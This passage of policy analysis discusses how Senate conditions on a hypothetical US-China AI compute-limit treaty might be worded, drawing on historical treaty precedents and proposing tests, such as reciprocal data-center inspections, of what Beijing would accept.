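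Partners would find a condition less insulting if its wording were reciprocal. The UK Foreign Office's *Accession of the United States of America to the Protocol of Signature* (1930) contains the 1929 compromise on the World Court, which gave an American objection the same force as a League member's vote. If the two sides still disagreed, the United States could leave without being accused of unfriendliness. An AI treaty could handle disputes over inspectors similarly, giving each side an equal right to object and setting a period for talks. But equal terms can still be bad if, for example, the United States and China both exempt their military data centers, which would not discriminate against either country but would prevent each from checking the sites it fears most.

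Moving a condition into domestic law works well when the condition concerns only Americans. China would have little reason to object if Congress passed a statute to compensate companies for stolen secrets, require reports from the President or set up warrant procedures. But other countries objected to the 1998 exemptions, which were also in domestic law, because the exemptions reduced US obligations to them. Congress also passed the exemptions after the convention had taken effect, when its partners could no longer refuse to let the United States join on those terms. An AI treaty would be safer if Congress passed the implementing law before the President ratified the treaty, so that China could see the final terms first.

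If Congress insisted on a right to refuse inspections, the President could at least promise not to use it. Tucker suggested this to George W. Bush in 2001, because conservatives in Congress would probably have resisted repealing such a right. The promise would have let Washington request an inspection elsewhere with less risk that the other country would claim the same right. But the promise would have bound only Bush, so it could not have reassured a partner for long.

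None of these remedies would make a ban on Chinese inspectors workable in a two-country treaty. Senators who insisted on such a ban would have to accept a treaty with more members or give up the compute limit.

### How to find out

The easiest way to test whether China would accept a condition is for Senate staff to draft it, swap the countries' names, and ask American intelligence officials and AI companies whether they could accept the result. If the officials would reject the Chinese version, senators should expect Beijing to reject theirs or use it against American inspectors.

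American diplomats could then show Beijing exact wording for a few conditions, starting with local analysis, the right to reject named inspectors and a guarantee on export laws. They should ask which of these China would accept and which it would apply to the United States. An answer approved by China's military and security services would be worth much more than one from the Foreign Ministry alone.

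Chinese scientists' views are a less reliable guide to what Beijing would accept. In July 2025 several of them, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign researchers in Shanghai in calling for verifiable limits on dangerous AI. The idea has respected advocates in China, but they do not control access to the country's data centers.

The two governments could learn more by each opening one civilian data center to the other's inspectors for a week, under identical rules. If China agreed, senators could see which protections it copied and whether the inspectors could still do their work. If it refused even with strict protections for its companies' secrets, the compute-limit agreement would have little chance, whatever conditions the Senate attached. Before the Senate voted, the Dutch and Japanese governments could say in writing what assurances on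 chipmaking equipment they would give, so that the President did not find out afterward that an ally would not cooperate.
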